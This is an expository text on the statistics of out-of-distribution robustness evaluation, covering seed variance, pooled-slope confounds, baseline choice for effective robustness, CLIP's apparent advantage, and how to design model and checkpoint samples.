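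Removing unstable runs could not have produced the two groups by itself, because some stable runs adopted neither rule. In these runs, the copied statements had fewer than five distinct sentence structures, and the models memorised those structures. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, runs reliably settled on a rule. Seed variation therefore depends on the training data as well as the test. An oscillating run's final score also depends on when training stopped, so the effects of seed and checkpoint are hard to separate.

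### Differences that do not carry over to new data

One seed can score higher than another just because it happens to do well on the particular items in the test set. Jordan (2023) measured this effect in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* by training the same small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. Jordan then split the test set in half and found that the best quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so training many networks and keeping the best would have gained almost nothing on new images.

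Jordan estimated the true differences between runs by subtracting the variation due to luck. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get test image *i* wrong. If a run's mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of accuracy on *n* images is

(1/*n*²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Differences between runs in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the whole distribution, add to this variance, so the excess over the formula estimates the variance of true accuracy. For the 64-epoch runs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points and the observed value was 0.149, so the standard deviation of true accuracy is about √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points. For the 4-epoch runs, the formula gives 0.22 and the observed value was 0.56, so the standard deviation of true accuracy is much larger, about 0.52 points.

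True differences between networks were larger under distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.071 on ImageNetV2, 0.18 on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, and 0.26 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. Jordan could not explain why distribution shift is accompanied by real differences. These differences are small compared with those on HANS or Camelyon17, but the best and worst of 50 such networks will typically differ by more than a point on ImageNet-Sketch.

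A seed that helped on one shift did not usually help on another. Across seeds, the R² between accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketches, was 0.14. For every other pair of test sets, it was below 0.01. These results give little evidence that some seeds produce generally more robust models than others.

Some kinds of training also produce real differences between seeds without a distribution shift. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large on a small set of sentence pairs, the true standard deviation between runs was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for BERT-Base.

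Jordan's estimate treats test items as independent draws from the distribution. That is reasonable for ImageNet but not for Camelyon17, where all the OOD images come from ten tissue slides. A network that makes errors on one slide because of its stain will get many images wrong together. The formula would count the resulting accuracy gap between networks as a true difference in quality, even if the gap would reverse on slides from another hospital.

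Recent work suggests that results also vary between seeds for a stricter kind of robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, stopping each once it reached 99.4% accuracy. For each of 100 images, they tried to prove that no pixel changes below a certain size could alter the network's answer. They succeeded on 54% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds. Accuracy varied by only 0.057 points.

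In this case, seeds that scored well on one half of the images also scored well on the other half, with correlations of 0.97 or more. On a second dataset, photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. The spread there was mostly 5 to 6 points, not much more than chance would produce with 100 images. These results concern guaranteed resistance to small changes, not OOD accuracy, and they come from only ten seeds per dataset.

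### Pooling several seeds

Even when seed differences are real, they can produce a spurious trend. Suppose that a researcher pretrains a network with three seeds, fine-tunes each copy, and tests it at an early and a late checkpoint:

| Pretraining seed | Early checkpoint: ID, OOD (%) | Late checkpoint: ID, OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94, 70 | 95, 68 |
| 2 | 95, 78 | 96, 76 |
| 3 | 96, 86 | 97, 84 |

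Within each seed, OOD accuracy falls by 2 percentage points for every percentage point of ID accuracy gained. But in a single line fitted to all six data points, OOD accuracy rises by about 5.3 percentage points for every percentage point of ID accuracy.

The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within seeds, −2, and the slope between the seeds' averages. Those averages are (94.5, 69), (95.5, 77) and (96.5, 85), so the slope between them is +8. Each slope counts in proportion to the variation in ID accuracy behind it. The sum of squared differences in ID accuracy is 1.5 within seeds and 4 between them, which gives

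(1.5 × (−2) + 4 × 8) / 5.5 = 29 / 5.5 ≈ 5.3.

Subtracting each seed's average from its points before fitting the line recovers the slope of −2. Teney and colleagues avoided the problem on Camelyon17 by plotting each pretrained network separately.

Someone deciding when to stop fine-tuning needs the slope within seeds, while someone choosing among pretrained networks needs the slope between seeds. Three networks are weak evidence for the slope between seeds, because even if ID and OOD levels were unrelated, the seed with the higher ID level would also have the higher OOD level in every pair one time in six. A researcher who presents the pooled line as the effect of further training is reporting a spurious trend.

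### Noise in ID accuracy

Measurement error can also flatten a trend among models with similar ID accuracies. If the true ID accuracies have standard deviation *s* and each measurement adds an independent error with standard deviation *e*, then on average

fitted slope ≈ true slope × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

Error in ID accuracy spreads the points horizontally without changing their OOD accuracy, which makes the fitted line flatter. Error in OOD accuracy only adds vertical scatter, as long as it is independent of the error in ID accuracy.

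A model with 95% accuracy on a test of 10,000 items has a sampling error of about 0.22 points. If the models' true in-distribution accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the fitted slope shrinks to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0484), or about 17% of its true size. A true slope of −2 would then appear as about −0.34, which a researcher could easily mistake for no relation.

The slope actually shrinks less because the models are evaluated on the same test set. An unusually easy set of items raises all their scores together, which shifts the points without changing their slope. On CIFAR-10, Jordan found that the usual formula for sampling error overstates the variance between runs by a factor of about 2.5. Dividing 0.0484 by 2.5 gives about 0.019, which makes the fitted slope about 34% of the true slope.

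Finished runs that differ only by seed may have true ID accuracies much closer together than 0.1 points. With Jordan's CIFAR-10 values of 0.033 points of true variation and 0.145 points of noise, the measured slope of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy shrinks to about 5% of its true size. A plot of such runs can show how much OOD accuracy varies, but hardly whether it depends on ID accuracy.

This weakens one of D'Amour and colleagues' findings. They report little correlation between their models' accuracies on ImageNet and on corrupted images, and conclude that the standard test does not predict the others. But by their own check, the differences in ImageNet accuracy were no larger than random errors would produce, so a weak correlation was likely whether or not the true accuracies were related. Their evidence from the spread in OOD accuracy does not have this problem.

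### What averages hide

Averaging over seeds reduces noise, and it works well when scores scatter around a single value, as they do on CIFAR-10. When scores fall into two groups, the average may not be close to any model's score. If half the runs in Qin and colleagues' task learned the correct rule and half learned the shortcut, their mean OOD accuracy would be 50%, although each model would score either 100% or 0%.

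The median can hide the failures. If four seeds score 98% and one scores 55%, the median is 98% and the mean is 89.4%. Tartaglini and colleagues report medians for their main results, though they mention the failing seeds in a note and plot every seed in an appendix.

On an ID/OOD plot of averages, a recipe that gives 98% OOD accuracy four times out of five and 55% otherwise would appear at nearly the same height as one that gives 89% every time. Making failures rarer would raise the first recipe's average, and so its apparent effective robustness, without improving the runs that already succeeded. A developer who trains and deploys only one model would still risk getting a failed run. A small study may miss this risk, because even if one run in five fails on average, five runs will all succeed about a third of the time.

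## Which models should set the baseline for effective robustness

Effective robustness is a model's distance from a line fitted to other models, so fitting the line to a different set of models can change the model's score without retraining or retesting it.

Taori and colleagues fitted their ImageNet line only to "standard" models. These were 78 networks, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, trained on the ordinary 1,000-class ImageNet data without any feature designed for robustness. Most of the other models in their testbed of 204 had such a feature (86 models) or were trained on much more data (30 models). Leaving these out keeps the line from shifting towards the models whose robustness is being tested.

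Few models stood clearly above the line. The highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. About 20 models exceeded one point. Several of these were trained on a billion Instagram images, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.2. GoogLeNet, an early network trained without any robustness intervention, scored 1.0, so ordinary models can differ from the line by about a point.

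### Predictions beyond the range of the baseline

The choice of baseline matters most for models that are more accurate than those that set it. Suppose that two researchers use different baseline models, and that both of their logit fits predict 62.9% OOD accuracy for a model with 75% ID accuracy. One fit has a slope of 0.92 and the other a slope of 1.05. The logit of 88% is 0.894 higher than the logit of 75%, and the logit of 62.9% is about 0.527, so for a model with 88% ID accuracy the fits predict

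0.527 + 0.92 × 0.894 = 1.349, or 79.4%,

0.527 + 1.05 × 0.894 = 1.466, or 81.2%.

A model that reaches 81.2% has 1.8 points of effective robustness against the first baseline and none against the second. Those 1.8 points are nearly as much as any model in the testbed of Taori and colleagues achieved on ImageNetV2. At 80% ID accuracy, the two fits differ by only 0.8 points.

The relation can also change slope outside the range of the baseline models. ImageNet-A is a test set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A line fitted only to the weaker models would make every stronger model look highly robust. Taori and colleagues fitted the two ranges separately.

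If the relation is straight, the uncertainty in the line follows from a standard formula. On the transformed scale, the standard error of the line at ID accuracy *x*₀ is

*s* × √(1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²),

where *s* is the scatter of the baseline models around the line, *n* is their number, *x*ᵢ are their transformed ID accuracies and *x̄* is the mean of these. Take 20 baseline models with ID accuracies centred on 75%, a standard deviation of about 4 points, and a scatter of about one point around the line. The 95% confidence interval for the line is then about ±0.5 points at 75% ID accuracy and ±1.5 points at 88%.

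Taori and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They refitted the line to 1,000 random samples of the models, drawn with replacement, and plotted a 95% confidence region for the fit. They also gave each model's accuracy a confidence interval. A claim of effective robustness needs to account for both uncertainties and for the scatter of ordinary models around the line, because a model can be one percentage point above a precisely estimated line without being unusual. Bootstrapping cannot detect a bend in the trend beyond the baseline's range or correct a poor choice of baseline. Researchers should therefore also report the range of ID accuracies used in the fit and how a model's effective robustness changes under other reasonable baselines.

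### CLIP's apparent advantage

The best-known claim of high effective robustness concerns CLIP, which can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the task's labelled examples, by matching each image to short descriptions such as "a photo of a goldfinch". In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) write that CLIP's developers reported it narrowed the robustness gap by up to 75% compared with a standard model of equal ImageNet accuracy.

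| Test set | Standard ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP ResNet-101 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 56.1 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 44.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 41.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 68.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 29.4 |

CLIP is less accurate than the standard network on ImageNet but far more accurate on drawings and other renditions. It has high effective robustness even on ImageNetV2, where it is 8 points less accurate than the standard network. The fit that Andreassen and colleagues published predicts 49.4% on ImageNetV2 for a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 62.3%. CLIP exceeds this by 6.7 points, more than three times the highest effective robustness in the testbed of Taori and colleagues.

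The advantage did not extend to every kind of shift. Wang and colleagues found that, on artificially altered images and deliberate attacks, CLIP models were on average 11.8 points less accurate than the corresponding standard models.

### Why one ID test set favours models trained on other data

ImageNet is the in-distribution test set in these comparisons, but zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this mismatch makes CLIP look more robust than it is.

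Suppose model A, trained on ImageNet, scores 70% on an ImageNet test and 60% on a test drawn from another collection. Model B, trained on that other collection, scores 60% on the ImageNet test and 70% on the other, and both models score 58% on shifted data. If a typical ImageNet-trained model with 60% on ImageNet scores 48% on the shifted data, B appears to have 10 points of effective robustness. If the other collection were used for the in-distribution test and to train the baseline models, A would appear to have the same advantage over B.

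Shi and colleagues found this reversal in practice. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. The line for the YFCC models was generally higher when OOD accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, but the line for the ImageNet models was mostly higher when it was plotted against accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

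Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, *x* and *y*, at once:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = *w*₁ × logit(*x*) + *w*₂ × logit(*y*) + *b*.

The baseline is now a plane, and effective robustness is the distance from it.

To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues needed models with many combinations of the two ID accuracies, so they trained networks on 5% to 50% of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. YFCC and LAION, a larger collection of captioned images from the web, have no class labels. Shi and colleagues therefore made ID test sets by matching image tags or captions to ImageNet class names, and measured accuracy only on the classes present in every test set.

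The table shows effective robustness averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| Comparison | Models | One ID test set (points) | Two ID test sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | trained on ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | CLIP trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | CLIP trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

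The LAION models' advantage over the ImageNet models shrinks from 11 points to almost nothing. The ImageNet models have negative scores in the single-test column because Shi and colleagues fitted the baseline to all the models together, whereas Taori and colleagues used only standard models.

This choice also makes the near-zero averages less impressive. Shi and colleagues fitted the plane partly to the CLIP models, then measured those models' distance from it. A second ID accuracy that separates the two groups lets the plane absorb much of any difference between them. But the improvement in fit is too large to come from one extra parameter alone. For the 107 models in the LAION comparison, R² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.216 to 0.982.

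Models outside the fit provide a better test. Shi and colleagues downloaded OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP trained on 400 million LAION images. The models' average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, but that average combines 7.49 points on ImageNet-R with slightly negative scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The CLIP models in the fit had trained on at most 15 million LAION images, so applying the plane to the OpenCLIP models probably required extrapolation. The 7.49 points could be real robustness or an extrapolation error.

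Controlling for accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also removes most of the gap that Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.2 between networks trained on ImageNet and those trained on CIFAR-10. When Shi and colleagues applied this correction, the ImageNet models' effective robustness fell from 3.91 points to 0.56.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. They did not test OpenAI's CLIP, and their method requires knowing a model's training data, which OpenAI has not released.

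### Test images that were not unfamiliar

CLIP's advantage might also come from overlap between training and test data. Drawings are unfamiliar to a model trained on photographs, but images collected from the web include many drawings. Taori and colleagues had already reported up to 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R for some models with extra training data, but warned that this data might include renditions.

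Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured the overlap for LAION. They hand-labelled 19,000 of its images as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. With a strict threshold, at least 7.9% of a deduplicated set of 200 million LAION images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet.

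They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Natural test images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images was slightly higher. The model trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as ordinary LAION models on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but much less on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

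Removing near-copies of test images from the training data does not solve the problem, because a model can still learn what drawings look like from drawings outside the test set. An earlier study removed such near-copies and found that CLIP still generalised well, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions.

The evidence for OpenAI's private data is weaker. Wang and colleagues removed test images that closely resembled images in YFCC100M, part of which OpenAI had used to train CLIP. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on an artificially stylised test set. They take this as a sign that overlap had helped on natural images. But images with close matches in a large collection may also be typical and easy, so removing them could lower accuracy even if CLIP's training data contained nothing like them.

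The overlap explains much of CLIP's advantage on renditions but not its advantage on natural images, where the mismatched ID test is the more likely cause. The higher OOD accuracy is real in both cases, and a developer who needs a classifier for drawings benefits from a model trained on drawings. However, the result is not evidence that the model will also perform well on images unlike any in its training data.

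### The case for a single ID test set

A single ID test set is enough when all the models were trained on the same data. Shi and colleagues do not intend their plane to replace the single test set in that case, and the two methods can rank such models differently. Among CLIP models trained only on LAION, the two methods' rankings for ImageNetV2 were negatively correlated (Kendall's τ of −0.49). For each additional training source, the plane also requires another labelled test set and enough models to fit the extra dimension.

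For some purposes, a single test set is better even when the models' training data differ. A developer choosing between classifiers for ImageNet's classes may want to know which will keep more of its accuracy after a shift, whatever the reason. The developer can compare them directly using a baseline in ImageNet accuracy.

Controlling for accuracy on a second ID test can also remove part of the effect a researcher wants to measure. LAION contains millions of renditions, so a test set drawn from it probably contains some too. Accuracy on that test then partly measures skill with renditions, and controlling for it hides some of the advantage that LAION-trained models have on ImageNet-Sketch. The plane can therefore show that a model's OOD accuracy is predictable from its accuracy on its training distribution, but this doesn't show that the choice of training data brought no benefit.

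### Models trained from scratch as the baseline

To measure the benefit of pretraining, researchers need a baseline of models that were not pretrained. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) fitted their baseline to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with 55 pretrained models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. This largely avoids the mismatch that Shi and colleagues describe, because every model's final training was on ImageNet.

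On ImageNetV2, none of the pretrained models exceeded the line by more than 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images. On ImageNet-Sketch, some had substantial effective robustness. This difference fits the view that pretraining helps mainly when it supplies something missing from the task's own data.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a linear classifier. Suppose that the training inputs never vary in certain directions. Gradient descent then leaves the weights in those directions unchanged, so the final weights are

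weights determined by the training data + the part of the initial weights in the unused directions.

Pretraining changes the initial weights, so it can affect the classifier's answers only on inputs that vary in the unused directions. It cannot correct a misleading cue in the training data.

They tested this on altered ImageNet images. When a tint predicted the label in training but not in the OOD test, pretrained models had almost no effective robustness. When the OOD test used upside-down images, which the models had not seen in fine-tuning, their effective robustness was significant.

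The baseline for these altered images came from successive epochs of one vision transformer trained from scratch, a choice made to save computation. Using the same architecture as the pretrained models makes the comparison fairer, but a single training run does not show how much other models trained from scratch would scatter around the line.

### Tests with different classes

A baseline can also fail because the ID and OOD tests contain different classes. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark that fine-tunes a model on one ImageNet variant and tests it on the others. One analysis used the fine-tuning dataset as the ID test and calculated effective robustness on the other variants. Average effective robustness was negative for all 27 combinations of fine-tuning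 method and pretraining data, ranging from −0.3 to −31.7 points.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the negative scores to the difference in classes between the datasets. ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000, so a model fine-tuned on ImageNet-R can become very accurate on its 200 classes while forgetting many of the other 800. The baseline then predicts a high accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch that the model is unlikely to reach.

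Fine-tuning may distort the scores even when the classes match. If the baseline models did not train on ImageNet-R, a model fine-tuned on it will have unusually high ImageNet-R accuracy for its general ability, and the baseline will predict too high an accuracy for it on other datasets. Shi and colleagues describe the same bias in the opposite direction. The score nearest zero came from LoRA, a method that trains only small additions to a network's weights. Hwang and colleagues found that LoRA hardly learned the fine-tuning data in their experiments.

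A score of zero therefore does not indicate ordinary robustness in this analysis, but large differences between models may still be informative. With full fine-tuning, the model pretrained on two billion LAION images scored −31.7, while one pretrained on ImageNet scored −17.6. The LAION model also lost far more OOD accuracy than the ImageNet model in the benchmark's main comparison, which uses no baseline fit. Taori and colleagues avoided the class problem by calculating ID accuracy only on the classes that also appear in the OOD test.

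### Recent uses

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) shows how much an effective robustness score can depend on the baseline when the models cover a narrow range. Ponnock trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. Some were fine-tuned from a pretrained teacher's weights, while others started from random weights and learned to copy the teacher's attention maps, which record how much each part of an image draws on the others. The main results define effective robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and the fine-tuned models scored higher on this measure with all three seeds.

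Ponnock also calculated the usual distance from a fitted line, using three sets of baseline models. The table shows the fine-tuned model's score minus the copying model's, in probit units.

| Models that set the baseline | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 final models | −0.018 | −0.012 | +0.053 |
| Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch | −0.084 | −0.046 | +0.042 |
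| The same, plus the basic copying models | −0.034 | −0.026 | +0.052 |

With two of the seeds, the fine-tuned model now scores lower, because the line adjusts for that model's higher ID accuracy. The choice of baseline does not change the sign for any seed, but it changes the seed 0 difference more than fourfold, from −0.018 to −0.084. Near 50% accuracy, that change corresponds to about 2.6 percentage points. Ponnock notes that 24 models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3% are too few and too similar to determine the line well.

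Some current work on larger models measures robustness without a baseline fit. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the difference between ID and OOD performance among its metrics. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) compares four vision-language models on clean inputs and on inputs made harder, for example by blurring the image or adding misleading documents. The models score between 92.5% and 94.2% accuracy on the clean inputs and between 41.3% and 59.9% on the harder ones. The study also uses a robustness coefficient that penalises overconfidence.

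The small differences in clean accuracy could still explain part of the 18.6-point range between the models. If the relation had a slope of 1 on logit axes, the difference between 92.5% and 94.2% clean accuracy would correspond to about 7 points of accuracy under stress, near 50%. However, four models are too few to estimate the slope.

A baseline for language models would also have to account for their pretraining data, which largely determined the curves in *LLMs on the Line*. A baseline fitted to models trained on one collection of text could therefore give a positive or negative score to every model trained on another. When a developer keeps the training data private, outside researchers cannot build a matching ID test or rule out overlap with the OOD test.

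## How to design a sound sample of models

A researcher who plots 200 models usually wants to draw a conclusion about a wider group of models, which statisticians call the population. The choice of population determines which models belong in the sample.

### Choosing the population

Robustness studies mostly concern one of two populations of models. The first is the models practitioners would train, with standard architectures, common optimisers and reasonable settings. The second is every model an architecture can represent, including those that ordinary training would never find.

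Much of the dispute over inverse correlations depends on this choice of population. Miller and colleagues' conjecture is about something close to the practitioners' population, while Teney and colleagues used diverse classifiers to explore the wider one. Both teams can be right about the same dataset, because ordinary training may produce models whose OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, while a special search finds others with lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy.

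A correlation also needs a population with definite proportions of each kind of model. For example, a single correlation across the 1,000 ERM and 24,000 diverse classifiers on Camelyon17 would depend almost entirely on the diverse ones, which make up 96% of the points. With two diverse classifiers per run instead of 24, their share would have been 67%, and the correlation could have been quite different. Both shares reflect only the design of the experiment. For the population of all possible models, it makes more sense to ask how high OOD accuracy can go at each level of ID accuracy. Finding one model is enough to prove that a point on the plot is reachable, though a failed search doesn't prove that it isn't.

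A researcher studying the models practitioners use can write down a sampling rule, such as drawing architectures, optimisers and learning rates at random from recent papers on the task. Wenzel and colleagues kept learning rates and training lengths that included the best setting for every architecture, so their networks represent well-tuned models rather than everything ERM can produce.

### Choosing runs and checkpoints

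A crossed design trains every configuration (a combination of architecture, optimiser and settings) with every seed and every run length. If all the Adam runs last 10 epochs and all the SGD runs last 100, no later analysis can separate the effect of the optimiser from the effect of training length. Each length needs its own completed runs, with a learning-rate schedule set for that length, because a checkpoint saved before the learning rate has decayed may differ from a finished model.

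The training data can also be varied. *Evaluation of Seismic Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty* (2025) describes a design with 12 draws of training data and four random initialisations per draw. A statistical model then splits the leftover variation in performance into a part due to the data and a part due to training. For fine-tuned networks, pretraining seeds can replace data draws, as in Ding and colleagues' grid of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds.

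Two seeds per configuration are often too few to tell how much of a result is noise. *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines reliability as the share of the differences between units that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. One of its examples uses two scores of how hard each CIFAR-100 image is to learn, each averaged over two seeds. Some estimated reliabilities were zero or negative, as low as −0.06, although a share cannot be negative. Poor estimates distort the usual correction for noise, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.3 and the estimated reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.05, the "corrected" correlation is an impossible 1.9.

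Researchers should not filter configurations or runs by ID accuracy, because a narrow range of accuracies can hide a trend. For the same reason, they should avoid search methods that favor settings with high ID accuracy. Some runs will fail and need to be excluded, but the rule for excluding them should use criteria such as numerical overflow, not accuracy.

The team should also decide when to save checkpoints before training starts. Accuracy changes fastest early on, so evenly spaced checkpoints cluster at the high-accuracy end of the plot. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, saved models after 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 steps, for three seeds. They were comparing ways to detect unfamiliar text, not measuring OOD accuracy, but saving more often early in training suits both purposes.

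If a study reports only one checkpoint per run, the rule for picking it can change the result. In *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), a re-examination of systems that detect computer intrusions, graph neural networks had a large advantage over linear models when each run was represented by the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but the averages were much closer at the final checkpoint. Both comparisons used the same ten trained models of each type. The paper uses the final checkpoint as its main rule because that involves no selection, and also reports results under the other rule.

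After the main grid is complete, parts of the plot may still be nearly empty. Teams can often fill them with little extra compute by training on less data or by retraining only the last layer with a diversity loss. These extra models show which combinations of ID and OOD accuracy are possible. They should have their own colour on the plot and be left out of any baseline fit and any correlation meant to describe practitioners' models.

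### Choosing test items

All models should be tested on the same items. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes an experiment on language models that train on their own answers, in which seed 0 had been tested on a full set of problems and seeds 1 and 2 on only 175 of them. The seeds gave different results, but the different test sets could have been the cause. On the same 175 problems, the majority-vote method learned 20 problems and lost 11 with seed 0, but lost more than it learned with seed 1 (19 learned, 29 lost) and seed 2 (18 learned, 24 lost). The disagreement therefore came from the seeds. Because there were only three seeds, the study reports the spread across them instead of pooling them into one *p*-value.

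One OOD test is rarely enough. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models on small samples from either SNLI or MNLI, both sentence-pair datasets, and tested them on seven others. When trained on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether a checkpoint that does unusually well on one OOD test also does unusually well on another. For each test, they predicted OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, subtracted the prediction from the actual OOD accuracy, and correlated the differences across checkpoints. For the same pair of tests, the correlation was positive with some models and negative with others. They conclude that claims about generalisation need several OOD tests. This is good advice, but each correlation comes from the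 checkpoints of only three runs, so some of the changes in sign could be due to chance.

### How much information checkpoints carry

Because checkpoints from one run are so alike, they carry less information than their number suggests, and a short formula shows how much less. Let *m* be the number of runs, *k* the number of checkpoints per run, and ρ the correlation between two checkpoints from the same run. (This ρ is not the ρ of effective robustness.) For estimating an average, the checkpoints carry as much information as

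*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent models. The denominator is known as the design effect. With 10 runs, 20 checkpoints per run and ρ = 0.9, it is 1 + 19 × 0.9 = 18.1, so 200 points are worth about 200 / 18.1 ≈ 11 independent ones.

Adding more checkpoints per run hardly helps. With 100 per run, the 1,000 points are still equivalent to only 11.1 independent ones, and the effective sample size can never exceed *m*/ρ. Twenty runs with ten checkpoints each also give 200 points, but these are equivalent to 22 independent ones. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who share a clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that the effective sample size approaches the number of clinics when patients within a clinic are very alike, and that an analysis that ignores this gives confidence intervals that are too narrow.

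The correlation between checkpoints is not always a disadvantage. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, derive a more general design effect for comparing two groups,

1 + (*S* − 1)ρ,

where *S* measures how unevenly the two groups are spread over the clusters. Suppose that five of the ten runs use Adam and five use SGD. Every run then belongs entirely to one group, *S* is about 20, and the design effect is again 18.1. If a researcher instead compares the first ten checkpoints of every run with the last ten, *S* is 0 and the design effect is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The comparison is then far more precise than one between 200 unrelated models, because each run serves as its own control.

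This gain is limited because the formula assumes that the difference between early and late checkpoints is the same in every run. If the difference varies, the number of runs again limits what a study can conclude about future runs.

Counting pairs of models can similarly inflate the apparent sample size. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compares 20 fine-tuned models in 190 pairs and notes that the pairs are not 190 independent observations, because each model appears in 19 of them. The same caution applies to plots of agreement between pairs of models, like those of Baek and colleagues.

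### Separating the slopes

The analysis should start by plotting each run as a separate line over training time. A pooled plot can make one unstable run look like several stable runs that learned different things. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by saving each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the absolute change in OOD accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. A run that has settled on a rule scores near zero, whatever its accuracy.

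A multilevel model can then estimate the slope within runs and the slope between runs at the same time. Let *x*ᵢⱼ and *y*ᵢⱼ be the transformed ID and OOD accuracies of checkpoint *i* in run *j*, and let *x̄*ⱼ be the run's average ID value. The model is

*y*ᵢⱼ = α + β_W(*x*ᵢⱼ − *x̄*ⱼ) + β_B *x̄*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ(*x*ᵢⱼ − *x̄*ⱼ) + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here β_W is the average slope within runs and β_B is the slope between runs. The term *u*ⱼ allows each run to lie higher or lower than the others, *v*ⱼ allows each run its own slope, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remaining error.

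Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, use typing to illustrate the difference between within-person and between-person effects. A person who types faster than usual makes more mistakes, but people who type fast on average are more experienced and make fewer. In a simulation with 100 clusters of 20 observations, they set the within-cluster slope to 0.3 and the between-cluster slope to 1. A model that separated each observation from its cluster's average estimated the within-cluster slope as 0.30. A model with a single slope gave estimates from 0.32 to 0.49, depending on the amount of noise at each level. Seeds with different overall accuracies can distort a pooled ID/OOD trend in the same way.

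The between-run slope in this equation depends on the checkpoint grid, because a run with many early checkpoints has a lower average. For comparing finished models, using only the final checkpoint from each run is safer. If a study has several seeds per configuration, the statistical model also needs a level for configurations, because runs that differ only in seed are more alike than runs with different configurations. If the separate plots show OOD accuracy rising and then falling, the statistical model needs a curved term, because a straight within-run slope would average the two phases.

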